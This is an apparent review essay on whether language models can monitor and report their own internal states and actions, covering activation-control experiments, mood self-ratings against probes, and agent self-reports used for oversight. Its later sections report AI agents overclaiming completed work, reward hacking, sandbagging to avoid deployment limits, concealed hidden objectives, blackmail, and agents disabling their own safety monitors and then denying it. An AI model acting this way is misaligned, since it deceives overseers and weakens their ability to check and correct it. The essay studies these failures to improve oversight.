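Suppose the sentences labelled 1 are about helping strangers and those labelled 0 about cheating in exams. A model asked to imitate label 1 can write another sentence about helping, and processing that sentence will move its activations in the target direction. Language models are good at continuing patterns in text, and doing so requires no access to their activations. Singh and colleagues make this objection to Li's control results, as do Aoki and colleagues, but neither group tested it on sentences that the models wrote freely.

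Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, did so by separating the writer from the model whose activations they scored. The writer produces a sentence, software runs it through the other model, called the subject, and the writer sees the resulting score. Over 20 turns, the writer tries to raise or lower the score. The researchers assumed that a writer *W* moves the score of a different model *S* by

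effect = *m* + *a*<sub>W</sub> + *b*<sub>S</sub>,

where *m* is the average effect, *a*<sub>W</sub> is the writer's skill and *b*<sub>S</sub> is how easily the subject's scores move. They fitted this to all pairs of different models, then used it to predict how far each model should move its own score. If access to its own activations helps a model choose sentences, it should beat the prediction.

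The experiment used 42 scores, most with no obvious connection to meaning, scaled so that nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points. Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models hardly moved theirs. None of the five did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. The models that succeeded had apparently learned from the scores which sentences worked, and this approach was about as effective on other models as on themselves.

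### Control when the text is fixed

Implicit control avoids the simplest version of this objection, because the researchers choose the sentence. Aoki and colleagues argue that the model's plans could still explain Li's result. After reading the examples and the instruction to imitate label 1, a model may be preparing to write something kind when the researchers' sentence replaces its reply. Its activations could carry traces of the planned sentence, so they would have shifted, but only as a side effect of preparing to write.

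Their own experiment used no examples. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score from 0 to 100, which was the only feedback they saw. In one version the score rewarded one end of a direction, such as positive sentiment, and in another the opposite end. Of 120 comparisons, half on activations and half on how the model itself classified the sentence, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. That is far more than chance would produce, but all the effects were small, with *d* below 0.5 for activations. They were also inconsistent across models, with Qwen3-8B accounting for 19 of the 45 and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6.

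More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment sentences, where there is a simpler explanation than control. In the middle layer, activations drifted towards positive sentiment even when the scores were random. This drift raises scores that reward positivity and lowers scores that reward negativity. Rising scores might also make the conversation more cheerful, which would widen the gap between the two versions without the model controlling its activations.

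Baldelli and colleagues used a design that is less open to this problem. They told the model either to raise or to lower the same score, then subtracted the results of sessions with random scores. Most of their scores had nothing to do with sentiment, and the model had no examples to imitate and no other sentence to plan. After 30 turns, the gap between raising and lowering was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B, 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B, and at most 0.2 in the other seven models.

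So three open models from 2026 still show implicit control despite the objection, but the effect is less than a tenth of what the best writers achieved by choosing their words. The effect might also be smaller than it looks, since Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to raise or lower them. The models that Lindsey told to think about aquariums while copying a sentence had an easier task, because the prompt named the concept.

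Even a reliable shift in activations would be limited evidence of self-monitoring. In these control experiments, software measures the activations and gives the model the score as text. A model could learn to change that score without any internal signal of where its activations lie.

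## Do a model's ratings of its mood track anything inside it?

In the neurofeedback experiments, software computed the correct answer to every question about a model's activations. Developers also ask models how happy or content they are, but nobody has correct answers to compare the models' replies with.

Anthropic asks models to rate their mood in the welfare assessments in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, reports that the model's ratings of its own sentiment in automated interviews were highly consistent and similar to those of other recent models. The earlier Mythos Preview rated itself "mildly negative" in 43.2% of cases, according to *Section 5*, a digest of its system card. Other researchers have given models emotion questionnaires.

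Consistent ratings can still be wrong, like the readings of a stuck thermometer. Mythos 5.1 itself often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. In Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence from inside the model. These remarks are also self-reports, so they don't show that the ratings are wrong, but the check Mythos 5 asked for is sensible.

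A useful rating of happiness would have to depend on the state the model was in before anyone asked about it. It would also have to reflect happiness rather than, say, interest, and the model's own state rather than the user's.

### Before and after the question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this on eight open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Most of the topics were everyday, such as moving to a new city, but 40, such as a user's latest rejected application, were meant to provoke a particular state.

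The researchers built a probe for wellbeing by having each model answer neutral questions twice, once instructed to be profoundly sad and once instructed to be profoundly happy. The probe is the direction in which the average activations differed between the two sets of answers, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies. They built probes for interest, focus and impulsivity the same way.

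After every turn, they asked the model "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?", or the equivalent for another state. They computed the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a model that gives 70% to 5 and 30% to 6 has a rating of 5.3. They kept the question and answer out of the conversation so that neither could affect later turns. They took two probe readings, one averaged over the model's last reply before the question and one at the token where its answer begins.

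Over the ten turns, average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell. Only impulsivity rose on both measures. The first two columns of numbers below show how many standard deviations (SD) the rating changed per SD of the probe score, after adjusting for this drift. The third shows how far the question moved the probe score, and the last shows the effect of steering the model from the low to the high end of the direction. All are averages over the eight models.

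| State | Association before the question | Association after the question | Shift caused by the question | Change in rating from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.8 SD | 2.1 points |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.3 SD | 0.9 points |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.1 SD | 0.9 points |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +3.0 SD | 1.0 points |

Among the combinations of model and state where the association was positive and significant, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the rating's variance before the question (13 of 32 combinations) and 13.6% after it (19 of 32). Including only significant results inflates both averages. Over all 32 combinations, they are 1.0% and 8.4%.

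Martorell and Bianchi also asked how the model had felt while writing its last response, because "right now" could mean the moment after the question, in which case the rating should match the later state. With this wording, the association with the earlier probe score rose by at most 0.05 and never exceeded 0.11.

### What asking does

One test, meant to isolate the effect of asking about mood, compared the probe score at the start of the answer with the score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. The median difference was 3.1 SD. A question about the length of the previous response, which didn't mention mood, produced the same median difference.

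The rating question scrambles the order of the probe scores, which is a greater problem than a constant shift because a constant shift, like poor calibration, would be easy to correct. The median correlation between probe scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies was 0.50, compared with 0.12 between an ordinary reply and the answer to a rating question.

It is less clear that the question changes anything like a mood. The model had to answer every question with a single digit and no explanation. The instructions for the bored replies included keeping responses minimal, so the interest probe may partly measure brevity. That probe moved furthest of the four, towards boredom, and preparing to write one digit could produce that shift by itself. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that other formats might give different results, but in this one the model produces its number from activations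 that retain little of the earlier state.

The way a question is introduced also affects a much stronger model. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on the Mythos 5 card, reports that emotion probes showed more joy and tranquility, and less sadness and fear, when the question was presented as part of an interview by Anthropic's welfare team. According to Martorell and Bianchi, the card compares numeric sentiment ratings with emotion probes only after the question, and finds at most moderate correlations.

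### Which state, and whose?

A rating was most strongly associated with its own state's probe in 9 of the 32 cases, compared with 8 expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The probes overlap somewhat, but their similarity explained at most 11% of the variation in the associations between ratings and other states' probes.

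The models did only slightly better at separating themselves from the user. When Martorell and Bianchi asked how happy, interested or impulsive the user seemed, the answers tracked the model's self-rating almost as closely as its answers about "the assistant" did. For focus, the answers about the user tracked the self-rating more closely than those about the assistant. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user more clearly, but their ratings were no more closely tied to their state before the question was asked and no more specific to the state being rated.

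### Why steering still moves the ratings

Steering along a state's direction changed the model's rating of that state as expected in 25 of the 32 cases. However, ratings can measure a state poorly even when steering has a large effect on them.

Let *s* be the probe score in SD, and suppose that

rating = 5 + 0.1*s* + other influences.

Steering *s* from −10 to 10 raises the rating by 2 points. But *s* has an SD of 1 in ordinary conversation, so its contribution to the rating has an SD of only 0.1 points. If the rating's total SD is 0.7 and the other influences are independent of *s*, then *s* explains 0.1²/0.7², or 2%, of the rating's variance, and the other influences explain the rest. The size of the steering in this example is realistic, since steering Llama 3.2 3B moved the probe score on its last reply by 9 to 16 SD.

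The timing of the steering matters too. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering only the conversation before the question changed the ratings of happiness, interest and impulsivity by at most 0.04 points. It changed the focus rating by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 when the steering covered everything. Steering from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the full effect. The ratings therefore depend mainly on the activations while the model is answering. Confidence seems to work differently, because Gemma's stated confidence changed when Kumaran and colleagues steered the newline before the request for a rating.

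Some of the steering effects may also be nonspecific. Martorell and Bianchi compared their four probe directions with 20 random ones in the two smallest Llama models. In the 3B model, three of the four probe directions moved the rating more than every random direction did. In the 1B model, only the wellbeing direction did. For the other three states, most of the random directions moved the rating more than the probe direction.

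### Are the probes a fair standard?

A weak association between a rating and a probe could also mean that the probe measures the state poorly. The researchers checked the probes in two ways that didn't involve ratings. They steered replies in opposite directions and had another model choose which sounded happier, more interested and so on. It picked the intended reply 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and state. They also told models to respond "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, removed the instruction and read the probe on the reply. The scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 cases, and significantly in 31.

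Both checks concern the tone of what the model writes. If a model had a mood that didn't show in its tone, these probes would miss it, and a rating that tracked it perfectly could look worthless. Martorell and Bianchi reply that a self-report that doesn't even track the affect in the model's previous reply is a poor measure of that affect. That is fair, but the ratings might still track something else. The probe's better performance after the question is also hard to interpret, because the probe may partly pick up the number the model is about to write.

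A model may have no lasting mood for its ratings to track. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that the model's emotion representations follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and don't persistently track the emotional state of the assistant or anyone else. The model could still reconstruct such a state by attending to earlier tokens, so a rating might summarise the conversation without reading a stored mood.

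Using both ratings and probes doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, warns that a developer who relies on self-reports and emotion representations may end up optimising them. Both could then improve without any improvement in what they are supposed to measure.

### Do these states affect behavior?

An internal state can change what a model does even if the model never monitors it or reports it accurately. To test the effect of such states directly, Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

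The resulting directions respond to more than emotional words. In the prompt "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", raising only the dose from safe to dangerous changed the emotion readings.

The researchers then had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" one (−0.74).

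Next, they steered Claude while it read half of the activities. Steering with the "blissful" direction raised those activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against some alternative would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering correlated strongly with the original correlations (0.85).

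This is good evidence that the directions influence choices. But because the researchers steered only the words describing an activity, they may have made the activity seem blissful without putting Claude in a better mood. Claude was also only asked to choose, and didn't have to do the work it chose. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion representations also affect behavior that matters more in practice, including how often Claude games its tasks' scoring, resorts to blackmail or flatters users.

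None of these cases required Claude to rate its mood and then act on the rating. Researchers could test whether a model uses such a rating by inserting a false one into the conversation and seeing whether the model's later choices change, as Theron did with confidence figures in maths solutions.

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied states closer to self-monitoring, including a model's assessment of its own ability and its awareness of being tested. They trained probes on pairs of prompts that posed the same question after different introductions. For self-assessed ability, one prompt began with "You are a mathematical expert with years of experience" and the other with "You are a small model that often makes mistakes". Across six such contrasts, the probes averaged 63% accuracy in Qwen3-0.6B and nearly 100%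 in the 30- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

Such a probe may only be detecting the introduction. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for effort was already perfect after the first layer. On a different set of questions, the probes averaged 81% across four Qwen models of different sizes, but Li and colleagues put the same introductions in front of those questions. The results show that the models represent what a prompt has told them about themselves, which may have little to do with their ability.

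In the headline result, steering Qwen3-14B from low to high self-assessed ability raised its accuracy on school maths from 25% to 44%. The test had only 16 questions, so the model went from 4 right answers to 7, and it got 6 right without steering. The same steering lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 14 right answers to 13. Qwen3-0.6B, tested on 200 questions, went from 14% to 17%. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that raising a model's self-assessed ability improves its reasoning.

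The effort direction had a clearer effect. Steering the 30-billion-parameter model towards low effort cut its answers from 680 words to 491, while the number of right answers went from 13 to 14 out of 16. One of the introductions used to derive this direction told the model to give only the final answer, so the steering may simply have had the same effect as that instruction.

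## Can developers use models' self-reports to oversee them?

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did, and a person or another program uses the summary to decide whether to accept the work. This is external use of a self-report. Developers can often check such a summary, unlike a mood rating, because the software running the agent logs the files it opens and the commands it runs.

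### Comparing reports with logs

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues made this comparison for 12 models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked agents to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service, and describe the scope of their review. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They claimed to have reviewed everything in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the missed files in 213, and disclosed them in only 152, or 20%. Claude Fable 5 missed files in 53 of its 100 runs and claimed a complete review in 39 of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

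Each agent's context already contained a record of what it had opened, unless it had delegated the reading to other agents, so an accurate report would not have required introspection.

Agents report much more accurately on some other tasks. In *AutoformBench* (2026), they write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Of 2,969 final reports of success or failure, 2,959 agreed with an independent grader, and all ten errors were false claims of success. Agreement may be this high because Lean proofs are easy to test. The agreement rate also combines successes with failures, so it doesn't show what share of failures agents report as successes, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

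Clearer reporting rules may help. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had failed. A structured reporting policy was associated with far fewer false claims of success, and most responses remained useful.

A report can also be accurate but leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that final reports referred to about one action in eleven. Its method exaggerates the omissions because it matches each claim to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" covers one test run even if there were ten. More worryingly, the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than what they had done.

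Models answer questions about their general tendencies even less reliably. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct descriptions of how they would behave correlated at only 0.04 with their behavior and understated harmful behavior. When *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they usually present their corrections, they chose explicit admission of the mistake in 96.4% of responses, but the rate in actual tasks was 22.9%.

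### Rewarding honesty separately

If a single reward covers both an answer and the model's account of it, admitting a shortcut can lower the reward, so training may teach the model to hide shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this, which the company tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request, and the training software rewards the answer as usual.
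2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the incentives with a coding problem. An honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more on average. Suppose that denying the trick also fools the confession's grader half the time, but admitting it is rewarded 90% of the time because the admission shows the grader where to look. If the solution and the confession are each worth one point, cheating and confessing earns 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.0 for cheating and denying it.

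The model therefore loses no reward in training by being honest, but it still has an incentive to cheat. The separation applies only to rewards, and developers may still retrain or restrict a model because of what it admits. It also doesn't completely isolate the answers from the reports, since the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of added weights, and switches the adapter off while the model does its ordinary work.

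OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so in half of the cases, it would have concealed or overlooked about 9% of its violations, and if it did so in a fifth, 22%.

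OpenAI also trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became less accurate at judging its answers as training went on. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. This supports the idea that an admission is easier to check than an answer.

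Almost all the missed violations occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. Confessions therefore depend on error detection, which models often do poorly, as Gemma did when it checked its own trivia answers.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to name the misbehavior as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline, but an overseer would most want to know the motive that the model left out.

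### Disclosing hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit simple mistakes makes it disclose a secret objective. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered incorrectly in half of them, and in all of them it then correctly told the user whether its answer was true.

They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking flights for visitors while secretly favouring one airline, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The training had included nothing like this. When they questioned the original model afterwards, it never admitted having a hidden objective or revealed any of its details. The trained model nearly always admitted having one, and it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. It falsely claimed to have a hidden objective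 in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98.

The training made the model more honest about its objective but did not significantly change how often it achieved that objective. Some of this honesty may be disobedience, because the instruction to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions. In a separate test, the trained model followed the system prompt over a conflicting user 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Li, Phuong and Tan think this weaker obedience contributed to the increase in honesty but was probably not its main cause.

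In these tests, the objective was written in the prompt. An objective acquired in training is harder to report, because the model can't read it there. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues studied this case in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behavior when asked.

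They tested the adapter on 56 other models, each of which had one of 14 concerning behaviors and had been further trained not to admit it. An investigating agent that could use the adapter included the right behavior among its ten guesses 59% of the time. The rate was 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

Two of these models, whose training discouraged disclosure, never admitted their behavior under direct questioning, but described it in 22% and 26% of responses once Shenoy and colleagues added the adapter. Training had suppressed the admissions but left the behavior in place, along with enough information to describe it. A developer who penalises admissions could therefore see fewer of them and wrongly conclude that the model's behavior had improved.

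The adapter has serious limitations. One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in the reward model used to train it. With the adapter, it disclosed 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the underlying goal of scoring well with the reward model. The adapter also causes false reports. Models that didn't sandbag claimed some form of sandbagging in 15.8% of responses, compared with 33.0% for two models that did. One such claim therefore only roughly doubles the odds of sandbagging. If 1% of models sandbag, it raises the probability that a given model does to about 2%.

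### Explaining a model's computations

A model's account of why it gave an answer is harder to verify than a list of the files it read. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) addressed this by determining the right explanations experimentally. For example, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, then removed it to see whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict the result and tested it on new questions.

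The trained copy correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would become in 83.4% of cases. A Llama 3.1 8B model with the same training did so in 58.1%, and untrained Qwen in 8.9%. Untrained Qwen said that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint changed the answer in about half. The trained copy was also more accurate than Llama at predicting the results of patching Qwen's activations (64.0% versus 54.1%).

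Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access. The comparison is good because both models learned from the same examples. However, privileged access need not mean observing the original computation. A copy of Qwen may be able to work out what Qwen would answer without the hint, much as people predict their own choices by imagining the situation.

Similarity between models also matters. In a third task, models described what features in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent. The older Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The researchers warn that fluent explanations could lead people to trust a model too much, and that people need to check important explanations with experiments.

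### Does the source of a report matter?

When a model confesses, it can reread its answer and also attend to the activations it computed while writing that answer. Barak and colleagues suggest that these activations could make confessions more accurate, but they had not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own transcripts than on another model's.

In a related test in *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan had the original GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks and then questioned the fine-tuned model about the transcripts as though they were its own. The fine-tuned model detected hidden objectives almost as well as before, though it revealed fewer details. Rereading the transcripts therefore explains much of the original result, which isn't surprising when the objective is in the prompt. However, the two models were nearly identical, so the test doesn't show how well an unrelated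 model would do.

A self-report based on rereading the transcript is adequate for checking whether an agent opened a file, but another model could read the same transcript and might be less biased toward defending the work. Self-reports are most valuable when the transcript lacks the answer, as with an objective learned in training or a reason the model never wrote down. Results from the introspection adapter suggest that models can sometimes supply this information, but the adapter also produces false reports, so it is better for suggesting what to investigate than for drawing conclusions.

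### Choosing between reports, probes and logs

Probes don't rely on the model answering honestly. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested several lie detectors, including a probe that reads a model's activations as it answers whether it lied in its last message. When prompts told models to lie, this probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and honest answers, so chance is 0.5. On models trained to lie about a hidden behavior, the probe's score fell to 0.65, and two other detectors based on activations or token probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and 0.50.

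Some of this loss came from cutoffs that no longer suited the new models. The probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, fell less, from 0.87 to 0.75. A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Asking a model sometimes works better than probing it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a model's reports predicted which ingredients it would avoid more accurately than a probe did. But the training that taught it to avoid them also made it worse at listing its constraints when asked.

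| Method | Cost | Coverage | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Cheap to request, but costly if it needs special training | Anything the overseer thinks to ask, including motives | False denials, invented admissions, mistakes the model hasn't noticed |
| Probe | Cheap to run, but needs labelled examples and access to activations | The property it learned to detect | Poor performance on new kinds of cases, unsuitable cutoffs |
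| Action log | Cheap to record, but slow to review | Recorded actions, but not the reasons for them | Missing records, reviewers who overlook or misread actions |

Reviewing the logs with software saves time but introduces errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the logs supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they considered unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its judgments.

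A model's admission tells an overseer what to check, but the overseer still needs to check when the model denies misbehavior. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring and that one of them had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An overseer can use a log to catch a false denial and still not know why the agent acted as it did. OpenAI had not determined whether its agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).
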